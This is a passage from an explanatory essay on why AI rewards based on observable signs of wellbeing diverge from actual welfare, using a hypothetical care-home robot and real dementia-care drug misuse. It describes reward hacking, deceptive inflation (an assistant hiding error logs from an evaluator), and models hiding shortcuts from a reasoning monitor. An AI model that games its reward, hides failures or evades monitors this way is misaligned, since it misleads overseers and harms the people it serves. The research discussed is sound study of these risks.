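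These precautions help, but they don't show that the score is right. The word "verifiable" in the paper's full title means that the score follows from stated reasoning, and a language model's reasoning can reach a wrong answer about how someone feels. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the score correlates with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy. But a correlation found among chatbots that weren't trained on the score may weaken once a chatbot is trained to maximise it. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and evaluation, so a chatbot that had learned which replies raise that particular model's scores would also do well on the benchmark.

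There are signs that the simulator rewards general reassurance. The best chatbot wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Versions trained without this step tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", yet one still scored 61.7. That version must have learned more than stock phrases, because a separate language-model judge rated it the best of the group at suggesting practical solutions. But Wang and colleagues write that the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when the chatbot has missed what the user wanted.

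In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user's hidden wish is to hear that they were not at fault, and in another 57 it is to receive sincere praise for what they did. Agreement or praise is therefore the way to a high score in about a quarter of the scenarios, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the user deserves either. Flattery would not work everywhere, because other scenarios call for self-examination or a critical analysis of the problem.

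Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding user who never reveals the hidden wish and shows less emotion. When they tested the best chatbot on users of this kind, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Chatbots trained on the demanding users from the start did even worse on the same test, scoring 44.7 with the reasoning step and 25.9 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a chatbot too little feedback to learn from early in training. If this holds for real people, a system like this will learn least from people who show little emotion, including residents who cannot speak.

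The study did not measure whether any real person felt better, either at the end of a conversation or a week later. The chatbot learned to raise one language model's estimate of how a person would feel. The simulated users presumably feel nothing, so there are no actual feelings behind that estimate. Learning to raise it may well overlap a good deal with learning to comfort people, but finding out how much would require testing the chatbot with real people.

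*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the framework that supplies RLVER's simulated users because a single model both plays the user and scores the conversation. In its own test, one model directs the scene, another plays the user without knowing the scoring criteria, and a third does the scoring. For training, the team built one judge to decide whether a reply sounds human and another to decide whether it is more empathetic than a reference answer. The empathy judge has to infer the user's needs from the conversation, because Zhang and colleagues don't trust people to report their own emotional needs accurately. The annotators who had taken part in the original dialogues checked the analysis behind the empathy judge's training data.

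Zhang and colleagues saw plenty of reward hacking. When they used an existing language model to judge how human the replies sounded, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that the judge wrongly rated as human. They also tried a conventional reward model, which picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for their own empathy judge on a stricter count. But when they trained a chatbot against the conventional model, its replies quickly grew to the maximum length, regardless of content. Longer replies had usually been better in the training data, and the reward model had come to rely on length. RLVER's check on length was therefore worth making, but more generally, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't show how reliable it will be once a system is trained to maximise its scores.

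On a harder test of 30 simulated conversations, the finished chatbot succeeded in 14, while the model it was trained from failed in all 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these conversations and had also written the reference answers for training, so the chatbot may have learned partly to match Gemini's standard of empathy.

### Processing others like oneself

All the systems described so far learn from a number that represents how well someone else is doing, but self-other overlap training doesn't use one. Neuroscientists have found that people who perform extreme acts of altruism show unusually similar brain activity for their own distress and other people's. Inspired by this finding, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes training language models to process statements about others more like statements about themselves,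 in the hope of making the models more honest.

One test of deception uses a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model counts as deceptive if it names the room with the cheap object. For training, the researchers write pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers run both sentences through the model, measure how much its internal activity differs between them, and adjust the model to shrink that difference, without rewarding it for honest answers.

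The work exists in two versions with the same title and different results, which are easy to mix up. In Carauleanu and colleagues' workshop version, the training compared the model's final outputs rather than its internal activity, and the only language model was Mistral 7B. The expanded version compared activity at a layer inside the network and added two larger models. Mistral's rates of deceptive answers, before and after training, were:

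| Scenario | Workshop version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 95.2% → 15.9% | 73.6% → 17.3% |
| Treasure hunt | 98.4% → 57.8% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Escape room | 100% → 94.6% | 98.8% → 59.2% |

The larger models in the expanded version improved more. In the burglar story, deception fell from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma 2 27B and to 2.7% in the 78-billion-parameter CalmeRys. Simply asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect.

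The treasure hunt and the escape room test whether honesty carries over to stories that the training didn't cover. It carried over almost completely in the larger models. In Mistral, it carried over partly to the treasure hunt in one version and partly to the escape room in the other, which suggests that transfer in a small model depends on details of the method that nobody yet understands.

To check whether the models had merely lost track of who was who, Carauleanu and colleagues described an object that the model and Bob had each seen in a different place, and asked where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time. So the models could tell Bob's beliefs from their own, at least when asked this directly.

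It is less clear why the models became honest. In one answer from the workshop version, the trained model correctly sends Bob to the dining room and explains that the plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others. The answer is honest, but the explanation makes no sense and has nothing to do with Bob's interests. In Gemma, deception fell by nine tenths, but the average difference between self and other across one set of layers did not change. The researchers then found a drop in this difference in the attention layers. That is compatible with their theory, but they looked there only after the first measure had shown no change.

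A second experiment used simple agents in a simulated space, where one agent could earn reward by luring another to a false target. The overlap training made the deceptive agent behave much more like an honest one, even though deception still earned reward.

Self-other overlap is incomplete as a way of responding to suffering. The models have no distress score to lower, so they would gain nothing by sedating people or masking their distress, but they also have no incentive to relieve pain. The experiments measure whether a model tells a burglar the truth, and a robot could be truthful about a resident's broken hip without calling the nurse. It is also unclear whether the overlap would survive in a system that had something to gain from losing it.

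### Does empathy come for free?

All these researchers added something to produce concern for others. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that this may be partly unnecessary, because empathy could arise by default in any mind that learns to predict its own rewards. An animal's brain has to guess how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. An efficient brain would also reuse concepts rather than store "my pain" and "your pain" as unrelated ideas. If it represents the two similarly, some of the badness it associates with my pain should carry over to yours. Millidge thought that AI systems with a similar design might come to care about people in the same way.

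Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* by comparing tofu and feta. They look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. A child who has never seen feta might expect to enjoy it, but will find out with the first bite. In the same way, Byrnes argues, I may briefly feel good when my friend Ahmed eats tofu, but I taste nothing and stay hungry, so my brain learns that his meals don't reward me.

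The correction could be quick if the learner can adjust its prediction for Ahmed without changing the one for itself. If it moved that prediction a twentieth of the way towards the truth each time, as the dementia robot did, half of the mistaken reward would be gone after 14 of Ahmed's meals and 99% after 90.

Byrnes agrees with Millidge that the concepts overlap, and that thinking about another person's happiness uses some of the same neurons as being happy. He thinks this overlap in meaning lasts, and that evolution may have built human sympathy on it, but he denies that it can sustain a motivation on its own. Millidge suggested that the brain might detect this spillover and attach real reward to it, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge also expects the effect to fade under strong optimisation, so the two agree more than the title of Byrnes's reply suggests.

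A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that concern for others might last without any special mechanism. If a young animal depends on its group, the welfare of others predicts its own, so the learner has no error to correct. Byrnes replied that people drop many childhood habits as soon as their circumstances change, and that he would expect them to drop this one too. If he is right, an AI system that helped people only because it depended on them could stop helping once it no longer depended on them.

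Yoshida and Man's experiments fit Byrnes's view, since Possessors never learned to share when they could see the Partner's hunger but their own reward didn't depend on it. But this is weak evidence against Millidge's view. The networks were tiny, and each agent's energy came in through a separate input, so there was little pressure to form a shared concept of hunger that might cause reward to generalize from the Possessor's own hunger to the Partner's.

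Self-other overlap training forces the representations of self and other together instead of relying on them to stay close. In the experiment with the false target, the overlap training continued alongside the reward for deception. Byrnes's argument implies that if the researchers had stopped the overlap training and left the reward running, the agent would have learned to separate self from other again and gone back to luring its companion away. Nobody seems to have run that test. If Byrnes is right, lasting concern needs a source of reward that doesn't fade, such as Yoshida and Man's coupling term or the sympathy reward that Byrnes attributes to the human brain. Both of these depend on an estimate of how someone else feels.

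## Why a reward on signs comes apart from welfare

The agents that Yoshida and Man trained to decode a partner's expression have the same limitation as the nursing-home robot, since both respond to signs of another's state. Researchers have worked out in some detail how rewarding these signs differs from rewarding the state itself. Their theorems apply broadly, but they don't establish how often a real system would go wrong.

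### Two ways to reward the same machine

Let $s$ be the state that matters, such as how hungry someone is or how much pain they are in. Let $m$ be everything else that affects how they look to the machine, such as a mask, a drug that stiffens the face, or the direction of the camera. The machine receives an observation $o = O(s, m)$. Different combinations of $s$ and $m$ can produce the same $o$, so the machine faces a partially observed decision problem, in which it has to act without knowing $s$ for certain.

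Designers could reward the machine for what it observes, $R(o)$, or for the latent state, $R(s)$. Consider an action that changes $m$ to $m'$ and leaves $s$ alone. Its immediate payoff is

$$R(O(s,m')) - R(O(s,m)) \ \text{ under } R(o), \qquad R(s) - R(s) = 0 \ \text{ under } R(s).$$

The action is worth taking under the reward on signs if the new observation scores better than the old one by more than any penalty for acting, but it has no value in itself under the reward on the state. A machine rewarded for $s$ might still wipe a dirty camera lens, but only because a clearer picture would help it improve $s$ later.

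Conversely, an action that improves $s$ without changing $o$ earns no reward under $R(o)$. If a resident never shows her pain, a robot rewarded on signs has no incentive to treat it. The same reward can therefore lead a robot to silence residents who complain and to leave unexpressed pain untreated.

### A partner who only looks fed

The following example is invented, but apart from the mask and the starting energies, its numbers come from Yoshida and Man's grid environment. In that environment, a Possessor carries food along a row of five cells to a trapped Partner. Energy ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 is ideal. Each agent uses 0.003 energy per step, a meal adds 0.1, and the run ends if either agent leaves the range. An agent's drive is its energy squared. The reward is 100 times the fall in the combined drive, which gives the Partner's drive a weight of 0.5. The Possessor therefore receives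 50 points for each unit by which the Partner's drive falls.

The Partner starts with an energy of −0.6 and a drive of 0.36. One meal brings its energy to −0.5 and its drive to 0.25, which earns the Possessor $50 \times 0.11 = 5.5$ points. Later meals earn less because drive is the square of energy, which makes severe hunger count more than mild hunger. Ignoring discounting and the energy the Partner burns in the meantime, six meals bring its energy to 0 and earn a total of 18 points.

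Suppose the Possessor could also put a mask on the Partner that shows the expression of an agent at energy 0. The decoder would correctly decode the mask's expression, the Partner's estimated drive would fall from 0.36 to 0, and the Possessor would immediately earn 18 points.

| What the Possessor does | Points for apparent energy | Points for true energy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one meal | 5.5 | 5.5 |
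| Gives six meals | 18 | 18 |
| Puts on the mask | 18 | 0 |
| Puts on the mask and never feeds the Partner | 18 | −32 |

The mask and the six meals earn the same reward under apparent energy, but in practice the mask is a much better option. Each meal takes ten steps: four to reach the food, one to pick it up, four to walk back and one to hand it over. The Partner burns 0.03 energy in that time, so each trip raises its energy by only 0.07, and full recovery takes about nine trips, or ninety steps. Yoshida and Man's agents discount future reward by 1% a step, so a point earned ninety steps from now is worth about 0.4 of a point now. The Possessor also has to spend time feeding itself.

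Once the mask is on, feeding the Partner brings no reward because its apparent energy is already ideal. Its true energy keeps falling by 0.003 per step. When it reaches −1, after about 133 steps, the run ends for both agents.

That is a weak deterrent. Because the reward is always a fall in drive, the points from a run add up to 100 times the difference between the first drive and the last, however long the run is. Discounting complicates this slightly. A Possessor that has already fed itself has almost nothing left to earn by keeping the run going. This also helps explain why the uncoupled Possessors in the original experiments let their Partners starve.

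If the reward uses the Partner's true energy, the Possessor gains nothing by using the mask. When the Partner declines, the Possessor loses 0.18 points on the next step and 32 points by the time the Partner dies, and it can avoid the loss only by feeding the Partner. Designers can use this reward only in a simulation, since nobody can look up a real resident's suffering.

Even true energy would be a poor measure of how well an animal in the Partner's place was doing. The Partner spends its whole life in the leftmost cell. A monkey confined there with a broken leg would still have zero drive at energy 0, the same as a healthy monkey free to move. The Possessor would earn no reward for opening the cage, and might lose some, since a Partner that wanders off is harder to feed. Moving from $R(o)$ to $R(s)$ stops a machine from earning reward by faking the state that the designers chose, but it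 doesn't help with anything they left out of that state.

### Why simplified rewards are nearly always hackable

An incomplete proxy is safe if raising it never makes things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that no useful incomplete proxy is safe in this sense if the machine is free to follow any policy.

Their definition compares policies by return, $J(\pi)$, the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable if there are two policies on which they disagree:

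$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, so raising the proxy return may leave the true return unchanged but can never lower it.

The theorem concerns the set $\Pi$ of all stochastic policies, which may choose among actions at random with any probabilities. Over that set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same. That is how Skalse and colleagues put it in their summary. Their formal statement allows one more case, in which the two rewards rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do. So if $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable and neither is constant, then

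$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \iff J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi') \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi' \in \Pi.$$

A proxy reward is hackable unless it is constant or ranks every policy correctly. A machine can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a proxy that ranks every policy correctly doesn't meaningfully simplify the true reward.

The reason lies in how returns add up. Write $x$ for the complete state of the world, including both $s$ and $m$. A policy's visit count $F^\pi(x,a)$ is the number of times it can expect to take action $a$ in state $x$, with later occasions discounted. The return is

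$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} R(x,a)\,F^\pi(x,a) = \langle R, F^\pi \rangle.$$

A policy's total reward works like a shopping bill, with visit counts as quantities and rewards as prices. Two reward functions are like two price lists for the same goods. Unless both lists rank all baskets in the same order, or one of them makes every basket cost the same, some small exchange of goods raises one bill and lowers the other. A shopper who has to buy whole crates may be unable to make that exchange, but policies that act at random can adjust their quantities as finely as they like. Skalse and colleagues prove that the visit counts of all such policies fill a solid region, with room for a small step in any direction.

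Their example of a cleaning robot illustrates the effect of the crates. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a point for the attic alone, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy is safe if the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, provided that it cleans each room fully or not at all. A higher score then means at least one more clean room among those two, which is enough to offset a dirty kitchen.

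Letting the robot act at random removes that protection. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time. It scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6. Switching from the first policy to the second gives up a clean kitchen for a 10-point increase in the chance of a clean attic, which the robot could not do when it had to clean whole rooms.

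The result is therefore more hopeful for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every reward function has a partner that is unhackable with it, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently. The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes the reward values until two policies that were ranked differently first tie. Stopping there gives a reward function that no longer distinguishes those two policies but does not reverse the order of any pair. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is finite whenever the environment is.

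But the existence of some safe proxy doesn't mean that the one a designer has in mind is safe. The reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable even among deterministic policies. As a rough rule for the house-cleaning example, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail it includes. A reward for feeding residents that ignored pain, confinement and loneliness would probably fail this rule. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help either. Both sets still allow fine adjustments, so the theorem applies to them in full.

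### How much the theorem proves

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, so the Partner's energy would have to come in small discrete steps. With that change, the rewards on apparent energy and true energy are both functions of the complete state $x$. Neither is constant, and they rank some policies differently because the mask raises only the reward on apparent energy. The pair is therefore hackable, as the table of points showed.

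Without the mask and with a perfect decoder, the reward on signs and the reward on welfare would be the same function, and there would be nothing to hack. How dangerous a proxy is depends on what the machine can do, so removing the mask may help more than improving the decoder.

Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the true loss is tiny and no training process would ever reach it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts pairs in which the proxy undervalues a very good outcome. In their example, an agent trained to wash dishes might, in principle, solve climate change instead. The proxy would not reward this, but the agent is unlikely to do it by accident. They suggest that later work could count only reversals above a certain size, or weight each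 one by how likely training is to reach it.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising imperfect, hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases in which the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. In a care home, a system that behaved this way would seem to succeed in a trial and later do serious harm. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report which finds that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The theorem cannot explain this improvement, because all of these models have hackable rewards in the formal sense. It means only that there is no guarantee against hacking, so how often hacking happens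 has to be measured.

### A faulty channel between the truth and the reward

An older line of work starts from the reward signal itself. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They write $\dot R$ for the true reward and $\hat R$ for the reward that the machine observes, and connect the two with a corruption function:

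$$\hat R(x) = C_x(\dot R(x)).$$

In most states $C_x$ changes nothing. In the shower, it turns every true reward into 1, so the observed reward is at its highest even though the true reward may be 0. The mask similarly makes every level of the Partner's energy appear as 0, the ideal. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is always within some small margin of the true reward, because all their examples violate it.

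"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward that a machine loses compared with a policy that knows the truth from the start. Its first theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof puts all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. For every possible world with true reward $\dot R$, there is another in which the true reward is $1 - \dot R$ and the corruption cancels the reversal, so the machine observes exactly the same thing in both. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Doing better in one therefore means doing worse in the other, and the machine has no evidence about which world it is in.

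In the nursing home example, the mirror world is one where residents grimace with pleasure and smile in agony. People dismiss that possibility because of what they know from having a body and knowing other people, which no amount of video of faces could teach a machine. So a designer has to build in some assumption about how signs relate to suffering before the machine can learn anything about suffering from signs.

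Mild assumptions turn out not to be enough. In their second negative result, Everitt and colleagues make things easy for the machine. Only a few states are corrupt, plenty of states are truly good, and the machine can travel to any state and stay there. They still construct cases in which a machine that maximises observed reward ends up with an average regret per step of

$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of states that nobody has certified as free of corruption. With a hundred such states, the machine loses 0.99 out of a possible 1.

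A machine that cares only about the true reward, and treats the observed reward as evidence of it, can also incur this loss. It cannot find out which states are corrupt, so it settles in the one that looks best on its evidence, and that one may be corrupt. This complicates the dispute between Loosemore and his critics, which was largely about whether a machine would care what its makers meant. A robot that wanted its residents to be free of pain, but could judge their pain only from their faces, could still choose the sedative. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical ward. Everitt and colleagues find that the problem can be partly avoided when a machine can learn a state's value from outside that state. This idea reappears later in the designs meant to keep the signal tied to suffering.

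### People who see only part of what happened

Replacing the sensor with a person can still produce a reward on signs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours and pick the better one, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the machine learns to maximise it. The people care about $s$, but they judge by what they can observe, so the inferred reward is on signs even though nobody wrote it that way.

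Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for an evaluator who sees the observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer whichever behaviour seems to have the higher return given that belief. Training then maximises how good a policy looks on average ($J_{\text{obs}}$) instead of how good it is ($J$).

In one of their examples, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure takes away 5. The assistant can also keep error messages out of the log, but hiding a failure this way takes away another point. The evaluator reads only the log. If CUDA doesn't appear there, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or failed to install CUDA and hidden the error,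 for a total of −5. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, the expected total is −2.

If the installation works half the time, the three options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

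Training selects hiding errors, even though honest logging is the best policy, because hiding errors looks a full point better to the evaluator. She already thinks there is a 50% chance that silence conceals a failure, but she would have to be more than 83% sure before honest logging looked better.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. People overestimate the policy by more than they would overestimate the best policy, so it looks better. A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different failure. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values a silent log at −4.4. Training now favours a fully logged attempt, which is worth −2.5 on average, because the log shows that the assistant concealed nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification,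 meaning that the assistant accepts a worse outcome to avoid being underestimated. A care robot might do the same by waking a resident every hour so that her family, watching by video, can see that she is comfortable.

Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers settings in which each state always produces the same observation. In those settings, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Like the result on hackability, the theorem gives no estimate of how large the loss will be. It also assumes an evaluator whose choices systematically follow her beliefs, an assumption the researchers regard as optimistic.

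The gap between reward and welfare would close if evaluators knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it. A nurse who knows that a robot sedates patients would not take a quiet ward as evidence that they are well. In training, though, evaluators usually see behaviour from a policy they don't know, and the policy keeps changing.

One could also tell the learning program what the evaluator can and cannot see, so that it can correct for her blind spots. Lang and colleagues tried this in simulation. It produced the right policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck, but in the case shown in the table the assistant went on hiding errors. It failed there because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices cannot show that she values the two differently. Similarly, if a sedated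 resident and a comfortable one look identical on video, a machine cannot learn which condition people would prefer from their comparisons of videos, however many they make.

### Penalties for what a monitor catches

The same reasoning applies when signs bring penalties instead of rewards. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The agent gains on average from breaking the rule if the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. As an invented example, suppose a violation gains 10 points, the penalty is 30, and the monitor catches one violation in four. The expected penalty is 7.5, so the agent still gains from the violation on average.

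Training can also make an agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers its expected penalty, so Baum argues that more training can make such a system less safe. A better monitor helps, but in his view it only continues a contest that people may need to win every time. Baum identifies an incentive but does not measure how strongly real agents respond to it.

Google has measured something close to this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

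*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, then for every 100 the model took at the start, 11 of them silent, it took about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because the quoted passage doesn't give the number of shortcuts in the comparison run, and they may have increased for other reasons. The figures come from one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so they cannot show how large the effect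 would be elsewhere.

In the notation used for the mask, the shortcuts are $s$ and the written reasoning is $o$. Pressure on $o$ changed $o$ but did not improve $s$. The closest match in the nursing home is the robot that teaches a resident not to complain by leaving whenever she moans. One important difference is that Google's engineers could compare the model's reasoning with its finished work, and so discovered that the reasoning no longer mentioned shortcuts the model was still taking. The resident's carers have no finished work to check, so if she stops moaning, they may believe that she feels better.

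## Sedating distress: antipsychotic drugs in dementia care

Like the imaginary robot that sedates a resident with a broken hip, staff in real nursing homes have quieted residents with drugs without addressing the cause of their distress. They used antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia and similar illnesses and which can also sedate.

American inspectors call a sedating drug a chemical restraint when a nursing home gives it for a reason other than treating a medical symptom. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, forbids homes to use chemical restraints for the convenience of staff. Under this definition, the same drug can be a treatment for one resident and a restraint for another, depending on why it is given.

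Doctors usually prescribe antipsychotics to people with dementia for agitation, a loose term for behaviour such as pacing, shouting or hitting out. *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances* (Husebo, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) reports that agitation or aggression affects more than half of nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia at any one time. Dementia itself may be the cause, but so may pain. *The relationship between pain and disruptive behaviors* (Ahn and Horgas, 2013), a study of 56,577 residents in Florida, notes that people who can no longer describe their pain may express it through disruptive behaviour. A resident may also be agitated because an infection has caused delirium, because somebody is undressing her without explanation and she is frightened, or because she needs the toilet. In all of these cases, a sedative can stop the shouting without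 addressing its cause.

### Forty inspections

The most detailed recent account is *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), a brief by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It draws on 40 inspections conducted from 2018 to 2021 for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees nursing homes. The brief is good evidence of how misuse happens, but it can't show how common misuse is, because the inspector general's office chose the inspections deliberately, partly for what inspectors had found. The office also did not independently check the inspectors' reports.

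In one Virginia home, a woman with dementia got upset and made noise at night when staff were slow to answer her call light. The home gave her antipsychotics and recorded night-time yelling as the reason. It also drugged a man who wanted to stay in bed. Staff regularly forced him into his wheelchair, and the drug was meant to calm him when he tried to climb out. Both residents were communicating clearly, and staff could have answered her light sooner and let him lie down.

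At another home, a psychologist noticed that a man with dementia seemed slightly more agitated, and his physician raised his antipsychotic dose. The man turned out to have pneumonia. After hospital treatment he came back much improved, even singing, but nobody reconsidered the higher dose. Agitation had been an early sign of his illness, and a dose strong enough to quiet him might have delayed the diagnosis.

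Staff were often frank about their reasons. One director of nursing said medication was always the first approach because it was "fastest and easiest". A psychiatrist said a man receiving monthly injections would do fine without them, but the home didn't have enough staff to deal with his behaviour. In the invented example with the distress score, the sedative similarly beat calling the nurse because it worked sooner.

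Staff at some homes already knew what would help. A 102-year-old woman fought staff who changed her incontinence brief, but she calmed down and cooperated when a nurse explained what was happening. Another woman hated the spray of the shower and was much calmer when staff poured water from a cup. Her home didn't include this in her care plan and gave her antipsychotics.

Other cases don't involve distress. A woman over 100 received an antipsychotic because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". Nurses in Louisiana gave an 88-year-old a second dose nearly every night to "keep it smooth sailing", although the physician had ordered it only if needed and the records showed no disruptive behaviour. They seem to have been trying to prevent trouble that might never have come. A home in New York could give no reason for drugging a quiet man who stayed in his room, and his prescription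 may have continued just because nobody stopped it.

CMS replied that its own inspections had caught all these cases and that it had already dealt with them. That is a fair point about these 40 homes. But CMS also said in the same reply that it cannot afford to complete all the inspections the law requires, so it has presumably missed other cases.

### What the drugs do, and when they are justified

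Since 2005 the FDA has put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on the newer "atypical" antipsychotics because they raise the risk of death in older people with dementia. It extended the warning to the older drugs in 2008. The FDA based the first warning on an analysis of 17 trials, in which patients on atypical antipsychotics had 1.6 to 1.7 times the risk of death of those on placebo (Mok, Carr and colleagues, 2024, *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*).

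Mok and colleagues then looked for other harms in the records of 173,910 people with dementia in England, of whom 35,339 started an antipsychotic. They matched each new user with up to 15 non-users and adjusted for differences in age, illnesses and other medicines. Within 90 days, 4.48% of users had developed pneumonia, compared with 1.49% of non-users. Users also had more strokes, blood clots, heart attacks, heart failure, fractures and kidney injuries. By 180 days the gap for pneumonia had grown to 3.83 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 26 people treated. The paper also reports one extra case for every nine people treated over the same period, but that number seems to come from its yearly rates and so overstates the risk over six months.

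In the first week, users were ten times as likely as non-users to develop pneumonia. The drugs may act that fast, for instance by making it harder to swallow safely. Or doctors may have prescribed antipsychotics to some patients who were agitated because they already had an infection, like the man whose agitation turned out to be pneumonia. In those cases the drug did not cause the pneumonia, but it treated the agitation rather than the infection.

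The same difficulty affects studies of deaths. Thant, Zenker and colleagues (2026), in *The consequences of antipsychotic medication use for people living with dementia*, combined observational studies and found that users' risk of death was 1.32 times that of non-users (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.56). Results varied widely. Several studies found no clear difference, and one from Taiwan found a risk about a third lower among users. Doctors tend to prescribe these drugs to people who are already frailer or more disturbed, and Thant and colleagues conclude that observational studies can't establish cause by themselves. The earlier placebo-controlled trials are better evidence about cause because they assigned people to the drug or placebo at random.

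Thant and colleagues describe modest benefits for aggression and psychosis to weigh against these risks. Husebo and colleagues report that in three trials of risperidone, one of the most widely used antipsychotics, agitation scores improved by 3%, 13% and 18% more than with placebo. Thant and colleagues found only two studies of antipsychotic use and quality of life. Neither was strong, and neither found a link between the two.

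Guidelines in England allow antipsychotics for people with dementia who might harm themselves or others, or whose agitation, hallucinations or delusions cause them severe distress, but only after other approaches have failed. Doctors should use the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time. The American Psychiatric Association sets similar conditions. European regulators approve only risperidone, for short-term treatment of persistent aggression in moderate to severe Alzheimer's disease when other approaches have not worked.

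*Distress in dementia*, an article defending psychiatrists who continue to prescribe antipsychotics, argues that they are really treating distress, which most trials don't measure directly. It holds that mental pain deserves treatment as much as physical pain does, and that relieving it can sometimes justify a greater risk of harm. The argument is strong for some residents. If a woman is terrified because she believes strangers are coming to kill her, a drug that weakens the belief reduces her suffering as well as her screaming. The same drug does nothing for the suffering of a woman who screams because nobody answers her call light. If a chart lists only "agitation", a reader can't tell which of them received the drug.

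### Treating pain instead

If agitation often expresses pain, treating the pain should reduce the agitation. Husebo and colleagues tested this on 352 agitated residents with moderate to severe dementia in 60 units of 18 Norwegian nursing homes. They randomised whole units because staff who had learned to look for pain would be unlikely to ignore it in residents assigned to the comparison group. In 33 units, residents received painkillers for eight weeks following a stepwise plan. Most started on paracetamol. Those who already took painkillers or could not swallow tablets could instead receive low-dose morphine, a patch containing the opioid buprenorphine, or pregabalin, which treats nerve pain. The other 27 units continued usual care.

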